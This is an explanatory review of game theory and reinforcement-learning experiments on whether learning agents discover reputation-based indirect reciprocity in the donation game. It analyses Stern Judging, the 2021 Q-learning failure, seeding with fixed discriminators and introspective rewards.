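# Can reinforcement-learning agents discover reputation-based cooperation without fixed partners or added rewards?

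## The donation game, reputations and what theory predicts

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which one person helps a stranger who never returns the favour, and a third party who knows about it later treats the helper better. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term and argued that moral systems are systems of this kind. Economists are interested in it because so much trade now happens between people who will deal with each other only once. Indirect reciprocity depends on information about how people have behaved, such as a seller's rating on eBay.

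Game theorists have a detailed account of when indirect reciprocity can last, and in most of their models successful strategies spread because others copy them. Researchers have more recently asked whether artificial agents can learn indirect reciprocity by trial and error. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a population of simple learning agents, which mostly ended up refusing to help one another, even under a rule for assigning reputations that theorists favour. Later experiments changed the algorithm, the rule, the make-up of the population or the reward, and some of them produced cooperation.

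### The donation game

In a donation game one agent, the donor, may pay a cost c so that another agent, the recipient, gains a larger benefit b. The examples below use c = 1 and b = 5, the values at which Anastassacos and colleagues ran most of their experiments. A donor who cooperates loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. A donor who defects pays nothing and the recipient gets nothing. When two agents play both roles towards each other at once, the donation game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs for the agent choosing the row:

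| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, yet two defectors get 0 each where two cooperators would get 4.

Two agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other's defections directly. Models of indirect reciprocity remove that possibility by drawing partners at random from a population. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 100 players and drew 125 donor-recipient pairs per generation, so a player had two or three interactions in a lifetime and a negligible chance of meeting a past partner. Learning experiments tend to use far fewer agents, often about ten, so the same pairs do meet repeatedly. But an agent that sees only its partner's reputation cannot tell who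 the partner is, so it still cannot reciprocate directly.

### Action rules and social norms

In the simplest models, a reputation is a single public label, good or bad. The action rule determines whether an agent cooperates, given the labels, and the social norm then determines which label the agent has afterwards.

Both are small lookup tables. An action rule that uses the agent's own label and the partner's has four entries, one for each pair of labels. Each entry is either "cooperate" or "defect", so there are 16 such rules. An agent that ignores its own label has only four rules to choose from: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only with good partners (the discriminator), or cooperate only with bad partners.

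Norms come in orders, according to how much information goes into the judgement. A first-order norm looks at the action alone. A second-order norm also takes in the label of the partner on the receiving end, which again gives four entries and 16 possible norms. A third-order norm adds the acting agent's previous label, for eight entries and 256 norms. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* lists four norms as the most common in the field, and they assign the following labels:

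| Norm | Cooperated with a good partner | Cooperated with a bad partner | Defected against a good partner | Defected against a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | good | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good | bad | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under all four norms, helping a good partner earns an agent a good reputation and refusing to help earns it a bad one. The norms differ in how they judge actions toward bad partners. Under image scoring, an agent's reputation reflects only its last action. Under Simple Standing, which *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) describes as the most generous norm in this family, nothing an agent does to a bad partner can hurt its reputation. Under Stern Judging, an agent must defect against bad partners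 to keep a good reputation.

Nowak and Sigmund introduced image scoring. In their original version, a player's score rose by one each time it helped and fell by one each time it refused, and each player helped only those whose score was at or above its own threshold. In one run without mutation, which started from random thresholds, every player had a threshold of zero after 166 generations. With mutation, the population cycled endlessly. Discriminating players gave way to unconditional helpers, defectors then exploited the helpers, and stricter discriminators later drove the defectors out.

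The cause lies in the last column of the table. If everybody else discriminates, a good label brings a benefit of 5 in the next round and a bad one brings nothing. Under image scoring, an agent gets a good label by cooperating with anyone, so if the label is worth the cost of 1 when the partner is good, it is also worth it when the partner is bad. The best reply to a population of discriminators is therefore to cooperate with everyone. A discriminator that refuses to help a defector gets a bad label, although only such refusals keep defectors from prospering. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, describes punishment under this norm as costly to the punisher. When nobody has a bad label, discriminators and unconditional cooperators behave identically, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance. Once discriminators become too rare, defectors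 take over.

The solution is to separate justified from unjustified defection, an idea that Sigmund traces to the economist Robert Sugden. In work from 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations of a third-order norm and an action rule. Only eight norms could support cooperation and, paired with the right action rule, keep out any minority that acted differently. These norms are known as the leading eight. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes what they have in common: a good agent who helps a good agent stays good, anyone who refuses a good agent becomes bad, a good agent can refuse a bad one and stay good, and a bad agent becomes good again by helping a good one. The norms differ in the label they assign to a good agent who helps a bad one, a bad agent who helps a bad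 one and a bad agent who refuses a bad one. The label in each case can be good or bad, which gives eight norms. The eight exclude image scoring but include Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the only two that ignore the acting agent's own previous label.

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named Stern Judging in *Stern-Judging*, which simulated competition between norms. Each of 64 tribes had 64 members and one third-order norm. Members copied the strategies of tribe members with higher payoffs, and when tribes came into conflict, the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. Stern Judging prevailed under every form of conflict that Pacheco and colleagues tried. They credit its lack of ambiguity, since every encounter offers one good move and one bad move, and a single good move restores a lost reputation. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, however, Stern Judging tolerates no more error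 than Simple Standing before losing its stability, and its advantage in simulations may come from the larger losses that those who deviate suffer under it. Its strong theoretical record still makes it a natural choice for testing learning agents.

### Two equilibria under one norm

Suppose that every agent discriminates, the norm is Stern Judging and all labels are good. Everyone cooperates and earns 4 per round. If one agent defects once and then goes back to discriminating, it earns 5 in the round of the defection, a gain of c = 1. Its label turns bad because its partner was good. In the next round, it cooperates with a good partner, who defects because of the bad label. The agent therefore earns −1 instead of 4, a loss of b = 5. Cooperating restores its label, and the partner's label stays good because it defected against a bad agent. From the third round on, all labels are good and everyone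 earns 4 again.

The defection therefore trades c now for b one round later. How the agent weighs the two depends on its discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. Defecting does not pay if

γb > c, or equivalently γ > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1 the threshold is 0.2, and learning experiments commonly set γ close to 1. The other situations do not raise this threshold. An agent facing a bad partner does better by defecting, because it saves 1 and keeps or regains a good label. An agent with a bad label facing a good partner has the same choice as before, between saving 1 now and gaining 5 in the next round. Defecting for longer does not help either. An agent that always defects earns 5 once and then nothing, which is better than earning 4 every round only if γ is below 0.2.

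Glynatsi and colleagues reach the same point without discounting. They compute how much more an agent with a good label earns over the long run than one with a bad label, and for Stern Judging and Simple Standing with discriminating agents the answer is exactly b. They also allow for three kinds of mistake. With probability μ the norm's verdict comes out reversed, with probability μₑ an agent that means to help fails to, and with probability ε an onlooker takes a defection for cooperation. Discriminating is then stable if and only if

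b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

Even with all three at 10 percent, the right-hand side is only about 1.54. A ratio of 5 is well above that, so if learners fail to cooperate at that ratio, the reason is unlikely to be that occasional errors destabilize the cooperative equilibrium.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the condition to reinforcement learning. They prove that a set of policies is stable under two standard learning algorithms if, in every situation, the prescribed action is strictly better for the agent than the alternative. When agents can reliably observe reputations, all of the leading eight meet this requirement if γ > c/b. For image scoring they obtain γq > c/b, where q is the probability of seeing the partner's reputation, similar to the condition q > c/b that Nowak and Sigmund found for evolving populations. But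 the image-scoring result assumes that agents always defect against bad recipients and learn only how to treat good ones, so it excludes helping everybody, the deviation that undermines image scoring.

Cooperation under Stern Judging is thus an equilibrium. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor or norm. If all the other agents defect regardless of the label they see, a good reputation brings no help, so an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gains nothing.

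One inequality connects the two cases. Let x be the share of discriminators among an agent's possible partners, and let the rest always defect. A good label now brings an expected benefit of only xb in the next round, since defectors ignore it. Helping a good partner pays if

γxb > c.

At x = 1 this is the condition for stable cooperation, and at x = 0 nothing can satisfy it. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, discriminating becomes the best response once slightly more than a fifth of the others discriminate. Below that share, each agent does best to defect, which keeps the share low. Anastassacos and colleagues compare the result to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all pursue it, while each is safer hunting a hare alone. The norm adds a good stable outcome to a game that had only a bad one, but agents still have to coordinate to reach it.

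Stern Judging, the norm that best protects cooperation once it exists, makes this harder because its labels carry no information while everyone defects. Under this norm, an agent that always defects becomes good if its last partner was bad, and bad if its last partner was good. If h is the share of good labels, its long-run value must satisfy h = 1 − h, so h is one half, even with random errors in assigning labels. Half of the defectors are therefore labelled good at any time, and their labels do not predict what they will do next. Simple Standing gives the same result, because the two norms treat defections alike. Under image scoring, the equations in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) imply that an unconditional defector is good only as often as an observer makes a mistake. In a defecting population under Stern Judging, a learner that tried treating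 good and bad partners differently would see no difference in how they treated it.

To an agent that starts without knowledge, "good" and "bad" are only the digits 1 and 0. Under Stern Judging, a population can also sustain full cooperation if everyone cooperates with 0s and defects against 1s, with everyone carrying a 0. Agents must settle on one reading of the labels, because a population divided between the two will often defect even though every member follows a conditional rule.

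All of this assumes that everyone agrees on each agent's label. Sigmund reviews what happens when each agent keeps its own list and sees only some of the interactions. Under Stern Judging, even a slight departure from shared information eventually made the labels random in simulations, with good and bad equally likely and no correlation between observers. Simple Standing holds up much better. In a rough calculation that treats observers' opinions as independent, the share of good labels is 1/(1 + √ε), where ε is now the chance that an intended donation fails. This share is about 91 percent when one donation in a hundred fails. Sigmund also points out that the leading eight are stable against agents who act differently under the same norm. This stability does not cover agents who judge differently, which matters when agents also have to learn the norm.

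### Copying successful strategies and learning from one's own payoffs

Most of these predictions come from evolutionary game theory, which does not require agents to reason or learn from experience. The modeller lists complete strategies, lets agents play them, and makes those with higher payoffs spread. In the simulations of Pacheco and colleagues, each individual copies the strategy of another member of its tribe, chosen with probability proportional to that member's payoff, and random changes to single entries keep all 16 action rules in the population. Anastassacos and colleagues cite evolutionary predictions of 70 to 75 percent cooperation for a population of about ten agents under Stern Judging, with b five times c.

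A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and adjusts to the payoffs it receives, without a list of strategies to choose from or any view of what others earn. An agent that copies a discriminator acquires the whole rule at once, including the response to labels it has seldom met, from someone who has already done well with it. A reinforcement learner must work out each response separately while the other agents are also changing. Geng and colleagues note that continuous-time versions of imitation and reinforcement learning can both take the form of the replicator equation, in which options that do better than average become more frequent. But they warn that a mechanism's success under imitation does not show that individuals can learn it from their own experience.

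Q-learning, the method in the 2021 experiments, keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step the agent moves one entry towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimated value of any action there, and the learning rate β sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a small probability, commonly written ε, it picks at random, because it can't update its estimate for an action it never tries. The term γ max Q(s′, a′) could teach an agent to protect its reputation. Defecting against a good partner gives the agent a bad label. When others discriminate by label, situations in which the agent has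 a bad label have lower values, so the update lowers the estimated value of defecting. This works only if the agent observes its own label as part of the situation. If it sees only the next partner's label, which its defection did not change, the update does not include this loss.

In a population of discriminators with γ = 0.99, always cooperating with good partners is worth 400 in total and defecting once is worth 396.05. The difference, γb − c = 3.95, is also only about one percent of the values an agent has to estimate, and it has to estimate them while every other agent's behaviour is changing. Random exploration does little to move a population out of defection. With ε = 0.1, agents in such a population cooperate in about one encounter in twenty, since half of their random actions are defections, but they help good and bad partners equally often, so no agent learns that a good reputation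 is worth having.

Policy-gradient methods, the other main family, directly adjust the agent's policy, a set of action probabilities typically produced by a neural network. After a stretch of play, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that preceded higher returns than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Actor-critic versions also train a critic, which estimates how good each situation is, and use it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. An agent that helps a stranger is credited only through its return, which mixes the effects of many encounters, most of them unrelated to that act. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that the central obstacle for both families is that the reward for an action reaches the agent only after third parties have assessed the action and future partners have changed their conduct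 in response. They say that such learners often collapse into constant-output policies, which cooperate or defect regardless of the labels they see.

### What the designer supplies

A finding that "agents learned to cooperate through reputation" can mean very different things, depending on what the experimenter built in. Three ingredients need to be distinguished, and the inequality γxb > c helps show what each does.

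The norm is one of them. An experimenter who imposes Stern Judging decides which acts deserve a good reputation and makes everyone agree on it, so the agents only have to learn an action rule. If they must also assign reputations, good conduct may not earn a good reputation, and the benefit on the left-hand side of the inequality can vanish even when others respond to reputations.

A designer can also supply some of the agents. Seeding a population with discriminators that never learn raises x, and with enough of them defection stops being an equilibrium for the rest. In the extreme case, a single learner has to find a best response to partners who are all fixed. Its success shows that an agent can learn the value of a reputation where reputations already count, but not how a self-play population, in which every agent is learning, would come to have such partners. Lin and colleagues stress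 that their method trains on the environment reward alone, without an intrinsic bonus, reward shaping or seeded strategies. But the task they set is to find a best response to an established population, so the partners are supplied in advance.

Adding an intrinsic reward for good standing, or rescaling the game's payoff by the agent's reputation, may make cooperation immediately worthwhile without any help from third parties. If agents then cooperate, that is weak evidence that they have discovered indirect reciprocity. The 2021 remedy also changes the reward, by basing part of it on how well an agent's policy would do against a copy of itself. A discriminator and an unconditional cooperator with good labels do equally well against such a copy, so this change favours cooperation but does little to favour conditional cooperation.

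Experiments combine these elements in different ways. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares its own agents with two earlier designs. One updates reputations by a predefined norm, Stern Judging, and the other uses rule-based agents and an altered reward. The strictest version of the question is whether a self-play population that receives only the environment reward and no norm will learn to label conduct and act on the labels. A milder version supplies the norm but keeps self-play and the unaltered reward. Universal defection is an equilibrium in both versions.

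## Q-learning agents under an imposed good norm: the 2021 failure

Anastassacos and colleagues tested the milder version of the question by imposing Stern Judging as the norm. They argue that the agents failed to cooperate because universal defection is also an equilibrium. But their description of what the agents observe is ambiguous, and on one reading the failure has a simpler cause.

### Ten learners under Stern Judging

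The population had ten agents. In each encounter, two agents drawn at random played the Prisoner's Dilemma form of the donation game. A central observer then gave both of them new labels using Stern Judging, reversing one verdict in a thousand by mistake. An episode lasted 200 encounters, and a run lasted 10,000 episodes. The experimenters fixed the cost c at 1, varied the benefit b, and ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

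The agents used tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.1. Each agent learned from experiences stored in a memory buffer, which was reset every episode so that the agent would not learn from encounters with outdated versions of the others. The exploration rate stayed constant because an agent whose partners keep changing has to keep trying both actions.

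Anastassacos and colleagues measured cooperation as the average reward in the second half of each run, divided by the reward full cooperation would give. Each act of help adds b − c to the population's total, so this is also the share of choices that were cooperative. Because agents explore at random, those that always prefer to defect still help 5 percent of the time. A population of discriminators would reach about 90 percent, since they sometimes defect at random and then briefly carry a bad label.

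At b/c = 10, cooperation reached about 40 percent. At b/c = 5, Stern Judging made a negligible difference compared with an ineffective norm that labels everybody bad whatever they do. Random exploration cannot explain why cooperation fell short of the evolutionary prediction of 70 to 75 percent, because the maximum cooperation possible with exploration is higher than that.

The training also seems to have been long enough. With these settings, each update closes a ten-thousandth of the gap between an agent's estimate and the long-run value if the agent stays in one situation and repeats the same action. If each of the 200 encounters involved a single pair, an agent played about 40 times per episode and 400,000 times per run, which leaves ample time for the estimates to settle. Anastassacos and colleagues also trained agents for 50,000 episodes in their seeding experiments, and unconditional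 defection still prevailed when they seeded no discriminators.

### Agents that also assign the reputations

The decentralised version of the experiment has no central observer. After each encounter, a third agent drawn at random from the population judges both players. It sees what a player did and the label of that player's partner, and it assigns the player a 0 or a 1. Agents must also learn how to judge, so their Q-tables gain entries for judging. A fully trained agent has one of 16 action rules and one of 16 norms, which makes 256 possible combinations. Judging earns no reward. The ratio b/c is 5, and the learning and exploration rates are unchanged.

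The agents quickly learned to defect unconditionally, so cooperation did not emerge. Anastassacos and colleagues note that unconditional defection makes reputations meaningless, which makes a useful norm harder to learn.

The inequality from the previous section can be extended to show how much harder this task is. Let m be the amount by which helping a good partner, instead of refusing, raises an agent's chance of getting a good label. Under a central observer who applies Stern Judging, m is almost 1. If agents judge for themselves, helping a good partner pays only if

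γmxb > c,

where x is again the share of discriminators, with everyone else defecting. At b/c = 5 the product mx has to exceed about 0.2. If m and x are equal, each must be about 0.45, whereas a central observer makes an x of 0.2 sufficient. If the agents' norms are spread evenly over all 16 possibilities, m is zero and no number of discriminators will make helping worthwhile.

Q-learning gives the judges little reason to raise m. A verdict can affect the judge's payoff only if the judge later meets the agent it labelled, or if better labels eventually change how the whole population behaves. A one-step update captures neither effect clearly. Once everybody defects, judges see help only when an agent explores, so they get little practice at judging it.

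This result is weak evidence about whether agents can learn a norm. The same learners had already failed at the same ratio when given a good norm, so they would probably have failed here even if they had all adopted Stern Judging.

### Is the defection equilibrium to blame?

Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the centralised failure partly to the fact that defection remains an equilibrium under Stern Judging. They add that agents behave erratically at first, so early observations are a poor guide to the strategies that others will settle on. Each agent also learns as if the others will keep behaving as they do now, which makes defection look more valuable than it would if the agent accounted for their responses.

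This account makes sense for agents that observe their own label. Early in training, an agent is about as likely to prefer helping 1s as helping 0s. On average, an agent's label therefore makes no difference to how others treat it, and every defection saves c. The Q-value estimates move towards defection before the population agrees on what the labels mean.

This reverses only if enough agents discriminate in the same direction at the same time. Suppose the rest defect and everyone takes a random action a tenth of the time. Discriminating then becomes the better policy once three of an agent's nine possible partners discriminate at b/c = 5, or two at b/c = 10. This is consistent with the higher cooperation at the higher ratio.

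But the defection equilibrium alone cannot explain the failure, because the evolutionary models have it too and still predict mostly cooperation. Treating others as fixed doesn't necessarily lead a learner to defect either, since it should still learn to discriminate if enough of the others do. So the failure must depend on where the population starts and how rarely chance carries it over the threshold.

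If that is right, the agents in each run should end up either mostly cooperating or mostly defecting. The average of 40 percent at b/c = 10 would roughly fit eight of the 20 runs coming close to the 90 percent ceiling and the other 12 staying near the 5 percent floor. Partial cooperation in every run could give the same average, but two stable equilibria would not explain it as easily.

### What the agents could see

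The other possible cause is the Q-table's inputs. The 16 action rules that Anastassacos and colleagues consider depend on both the agent's own label and its partner's, but they write that in the learning algorithm "states correspond to opponents' reputations". If that is literally true, an agent did not observe its own label when it chose an action. The argument below about what effect this would have is based on the update rule and does not come from the 2021 paper.

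Take the situation most favourable to cooperation. Everyone else discriminates, all labels are good, b is 5, c is 1, γ is 0.99 and exploration is negligible. A learner that has been cooperating considers a single defection against a good partner. Its estimates would approach the following values:

| Labels the agent observes | Cooperate | Defect once, then cooperate again |
|---|---|---|
| Its own and its partner's | 400 | 396.05 |
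| Its partner's only | 400 | 401 |

The first row repeats the comparison from the previous section. An agent that observes both labels sees that its own has turned bad, so defecting is worse than cooperating by 3.95.

After defecting, an agent that observes only its partner's label sees another good partner in the next round, just as it would after cooperating. It assigns the future a value of 400 in both cases, so the defection appears to be worth 5 + 0.99 × 400 = 401. When the next partner refuses to help, the update attributes the loss to the agent's action in that later encounter.

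The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let p be the probability that the current partner helps, and let W be the expected value of the next situation as the agent perceives it. For an agent that sees only its partner's label and follows a fixed policy with random exploration, the estimates approach

Q(cooperate) = pb − c + γW and Q(defect) = pb + γW.

The current partner responds to a label that the agent earned earlier, so p is the same for both actions. The next partner's label doesn't depend on what the agent does now, so W is also the same. Defection therefore looks better by exactly c, regardless of b, γ, the norm or the number of discriminators. The game still has a cooperative equilibrium, but these learners have no stable set of estimates that corresponds to it.

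Under this reading, the 2021 result would provide little evidence about coordination. Even a population that started out discriminating would tend to unlearn it, because each agent would keep finding that defection carries no penalty. If the agents did observe both labels, the update can credit good behaviour properly, and the existence of two equilibria could still explain the result.

Some cooperation is possible even with the partner's label alone, because the derivation assumes that the policy stays fixed while the estimates settle. Geng and colleagues analyse a related effect in two Q-learners that start with identical values and play the donation game with no reputations at all. While both prefer to cooperate, each updates its estimate for defection only when it explores. When defection comes to look better and both switch, their payoffs collapse. The estimate for defection then falls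 quickly, the seldom-updated estimate for cooperation stays high, and both switch back. The learners end up hovering at the point where the two actions look equally good, provided that

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

At b/c = 5 the limit is about 0.55, well above an exploration rate of 0.1. At that rate, the formula derived by Geng and colleagues implies that cooperation is the preferred action about 98 percent of the time. They do not count this as a genuine solution, because defection is still the better action and the cooperation depends on "insufficient exploration and biased value estimates".

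A learner that sees only its partner's label could similarly switch between cooperating and defecting among discriminators. Defecting would earn more until the learner's own label turned bad. Its estimate of defection's value would then fall, and it would go back to cooperating without learning why. Ten separate learners do not switch in unison as two identical ones do, so the 98 percent may not apply to them.

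This makes it hard to infer from the other results what the agents saw. The policies that Anastassacos and colleagues discuss are exactly the four available to an agent that sees only its partner's label, but the same four could also dominate if all 16 were available. In the seeding experiments, learners surrounded by enough fixed discriminators also learned to discriminate. Agents that observe both labels would be expected to do this, although hovering might look much the same in a count of learned policies. The literal wording favours the reading that agents saw only the partner's label, and none of the results rule it out.

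Later papers do not settle the matter. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) also leave the agent's own label out of its state, but they compensate by changing the update. Only one agent acts as donor at a time in their game. When an agent later receives help, or fails to, it credits the outcome to its most recent action as a donor. The update thus credits the benefit of a good reputation to the action that earned it, and their agents can learn to cooperate under Stern Judging. When they compare their design with the 2021 one, they mention the change from a two-sided to a one-sided game, but not what the earlier agents observed.

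*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) responds to the pessimistic results of 2021 and 2024, and concludes that the choice of learning algorithm and state representation is crucial. Its agents observe both their own and their opponent's reputation, and they reach cooperation under Stern Judging. This supports the idea that an agent's own reputation matters, but the population was also much larger than in 2021, with 500 agents instead of ten, and the paper does not report the effect of changing only the state. The decisive experiment would keep the ten agents and every other setting from 2021, and compare learners that see one reputation with learners that see both.

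### Initial values, exploration and learning rates

Even if the 2021 agents observed both labels, their failure might depend on the particular settings. Anastassacos and colleagues do not report the initial Q-values, and later work suggests that these can decide the outcome. Smit and Santos found that cooperation under Stern Judging depended heavily on the initial Q-values at lower benefit-to-cost ratios. They gave some agents initial values that already favoured cooperating only with good partners, and convergence to cooperation depended on how many agents started that way. Unlike seeded agents, these agents kept learning, but the designer had still supplied part of the solution.

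Learners reach the hovering state that Geng and colleagues describe only if their initial values are optimistic enough. In their analysis, raising exploration above the limit given earlier eliminates this state and leaves mutual defection as the only outcome. Those results concern a game without reputations, where cooperation is never an equilibrium. With reputations, exploration creates another problem, because each random action can give an agent a label that misrepresents its policy. At the 2021 exploration rate of 0.1, this reduces the benefit of a good label by only about a tenth, which is too little to destroy the cooperative equilibrium at b/c = 5.

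The learning rate affects how easily a population escapes defection. Geng and colleagues study this in a Stag Hunt, the kind of game Anastassacos and colleagues compare theirs to. Each learner averages over a batch of B experiences before updating its estimates with learning rate α. Because a batch is a finite sample, the estimates fluctuate, and a large enough fluctuation can tip both learners from mutual defection into cooperation. When exploration is rare, the rate of these escapes falls exponentially with B/α, so smaller batches and higher learning rates both help learners escape.

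The 2021 learning rate was 0.01, while Geng and colleagues used 0.1 in their simulations. For the same batch size, the exponent is ten times larger at the lower rate, so an escape that takes a moderate time at 0.1 may practically never happen at 0.01. The formula describes two learners in a game without reputations, so it indicates the direction of the effect in a population of ten but not its size. It also suggests a more specific version of the two-equilibria explanation, in which slow, steady learning may have kept the agents where their erratic early behaviour had put them.

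Chiva Gil compared several versions of Q-learning under Stern Judging and also found that agents reached cooperation more easily when their updates were noisier, or when their effective learning rate depended on how often they met a situation and took a given action in it. The 2021 failure therefore does not hold for Q-learning in general under a good norm, although it may be typical of a cautious learner with a low learning rate.

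### Reputation alone in a later study

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) comes closest to a replication. It mostly examines populations whose agents can punish each other or choose their partners, but one experiment removed both options and left agents with only reputations and past interactions to go on. All the agents ended up defecting. Dasgupta and Musolesi take this as further evidence that reputation is not a strong factor by itself and works only in combination with other mechanisms. Musolesi also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the two failures do not come from entirely separate groups.

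The design differs from the 2021 one in most respects. The standard population had five agents, each using a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. At the start of each episode, every agent got a random partner and played ten rounds with it, so direct retaliation was possible. Exploration began at 0.89 and declined to 0.01, the discount factor was 0.9, and the learning rate for the game was 0.1. Each run lasted 2,000 episodes, and Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated each experiment 20 times.

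These differences bear on the possible causes of the earlier failure. When Dasgupta and Musolesi feed reputations into the decision to cooperate, the network receives both agents' reputations and previous moves. If the reputation-only experiment used the same inputs, its agents failed even though they could see their own reputation, so a lack of that information could not explain their failure. Dasgupta and Musolesi also used a learning rate ten times that of the 2021 study, though learning rates in a neural network and in a table are not directly comparable.

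The norm, however, was much worse. With punishment removed, an agent's reputation rose by one when it cooperated and fell by one when it defected, whoever the partner was. This rule is image scoring, which does not keep cooperation stable even in theory, so the result cannot show that learners fail under a good norm. Dasgupta and Musolesi's general conclusion about reputation therefore depends mainly on the 2021 experiment, which they cite in support. That experiment used a single algorithm with one set of learning parameters.

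## Fixed cooperators and introspective rewards: the two 2021 remedies

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two ways to get their learners to stop defecting. Both draw on the idea from evolutionary game theory that cooperation can spread if cooperators meet each other more often than chance would allow, because the benefits of helping then go mostly to those who help. One remedy adds agents that always discriminate and never learn. The other adds a term to each agent's reward for how well its policy would do against a copy of itself. All of these experiments used b/c = 5, at which the unaided learners had mostly defected.

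### Seeding the population with discriminators

In the seeding experiments, some of the ten agents were fixed discriminators and the rest were the same Q-learners as before, trained for 50,000 episodes under Stern Judging. Cooperation rose suddenly when fixed discriminators reached 20 percent of the population, and it emerged reliably at or above that share. Anastassacos and colleagues report that populations of other sizes needed the same proportion. When they translated the learned Q-tables into action rules, they found that the learners had become discriminators too.

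The inequality γxb > c from the first section, where x is the share of discriminators among a learner's possible partners, gives a threshold of x ≈ 0.202, so it predicts a shift at about this point. This calculation is not in the 2021 paper, but it fits the paper's result.

A learner in a group of ten has nine possible partners, which gives the following returns:

| Seeds | Share of a learner's possible partners | Expected return γxb on a cost of 1 |
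|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.65 |

At least two seeds are needed. In a group of twenty, three seeds would return 0.78 and four 1.04, so the minimum is four, again 20 percent of the group. The calculation assumes that learners observe their own label and that seeds never explore. If the seeds acted at random a tenth of the time, two would return only 0.99, which is why the earlier estimate for discriminators that explore was three.

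The small margin at two seeds also helps explain why the shift is sudden. Ignoring exploration, the only learner to discriminate, alongside two seeds and seven defectors, earns roughly 0.58 per encounter, compared with about 0.49 if it defects like the others. Once it discriminates, the other learners have three discriminators among their possible partners, and a good label brings them 1.65. Each additional learner that switches strengthens the incentive for the rest. Chiva Gil observed a similar tipping point among 500 learners without any seeds, and found that it took fewer discriminators to reach under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

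If this explanation is right, the threshold should fall as the benefit rises. A group of ten should need only one seed at b/c = 10, but four at b/c = 3. Anastassacos and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the number of seeds only at a ratio of 5.

The same arithmetic shows why the seeds have to be fixed. Each of two seeds has only one other seed among its nine possible partners, so a good label earns it 0.55 while the learners defect. If the seeds could learn, they would do better by defecting too, so the designer keeps them discriminating at a loss until the learners also discriminate.

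Seeds also determine which label earns cooperation. They help only partners labelled 1, so a learner must earn a 1 to get their help. Anastassacos and colleagues found that the mirror rule, which cooperates only with partners labelled 0, was absent in the long run. But two seeds would be too few to overturn the mirror rule if all eight learners already followed it. Each learner would then have seven possible partners that help 0s and two that help 1s, so it would do better to keep its 0. The seeds therefore probably have their effect early, when the learners have not yet settled on either rule and a small advantage for one label can decide between them.

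Anastassacos and colleagues also ran the seeding experiment under the norm that labels everybody bad, and conclude that seeding helps only when the norm is effective. But seeds that help only good partners refuse nearly everyone under that norm, so they behaved almost like fixed defectors. The comparison therefore shows that the seeds need working labels, but not whether learners would have responded to fixed agents that kept helping.

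Fixed agents can also promote cooperation without reputations, though the effect may not involve the same kind of threshold. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mixed Q-learners on a grid with players that copied a random neighbour's last move. Cooperation rose with the share of copiers, from about 29 percent among Q-learners alone to nearly 100 percent when copiers made up more than 80 percent of the population.

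### Rewarding an agent for how it would treat itself

The other remedy leaves every agent free to learn but changes what it learns from. Agent i receives

Rᵢ = αUᵢ + (1 − α)Sᵢ,

where Uᵢ is its payoff in the actual encounter and Sᵢ is the payoff it would get against a copy of itself. Anastassacos and colleagues call this introspection. The simulated encounter takes the agent's current label as an input but does not change anybody's label. Computing S requires knowledge of the game that ordinary Q-learners do not need. When *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* used this reward in a baseline, the experimenters gave those agents the payoff matrix.

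Let w = 1 − α be the weight on the simulated encounter. The copy has the same label as the agent, so S depends only on how the agent treats partners who share its label. Suppose the real partner is one of them, and compare a policy of helping such partners with a policy of refusing them. Helping lowers U by c and raises S from 0 to b − c, so the agent's reward changes by

−(1 − w)c + w(b − c) = wb − c.

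The real partner's action adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Cooperation therefore pays whatever the others do, provided that w > c/b, which means w > 0.2 at b/c = 5. With w = 0.4, for example, the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | 1 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

Cooperating now earns 1 more than defecting in either column, so the dilemma disappears without any third party having to respond to anyone's reputation.

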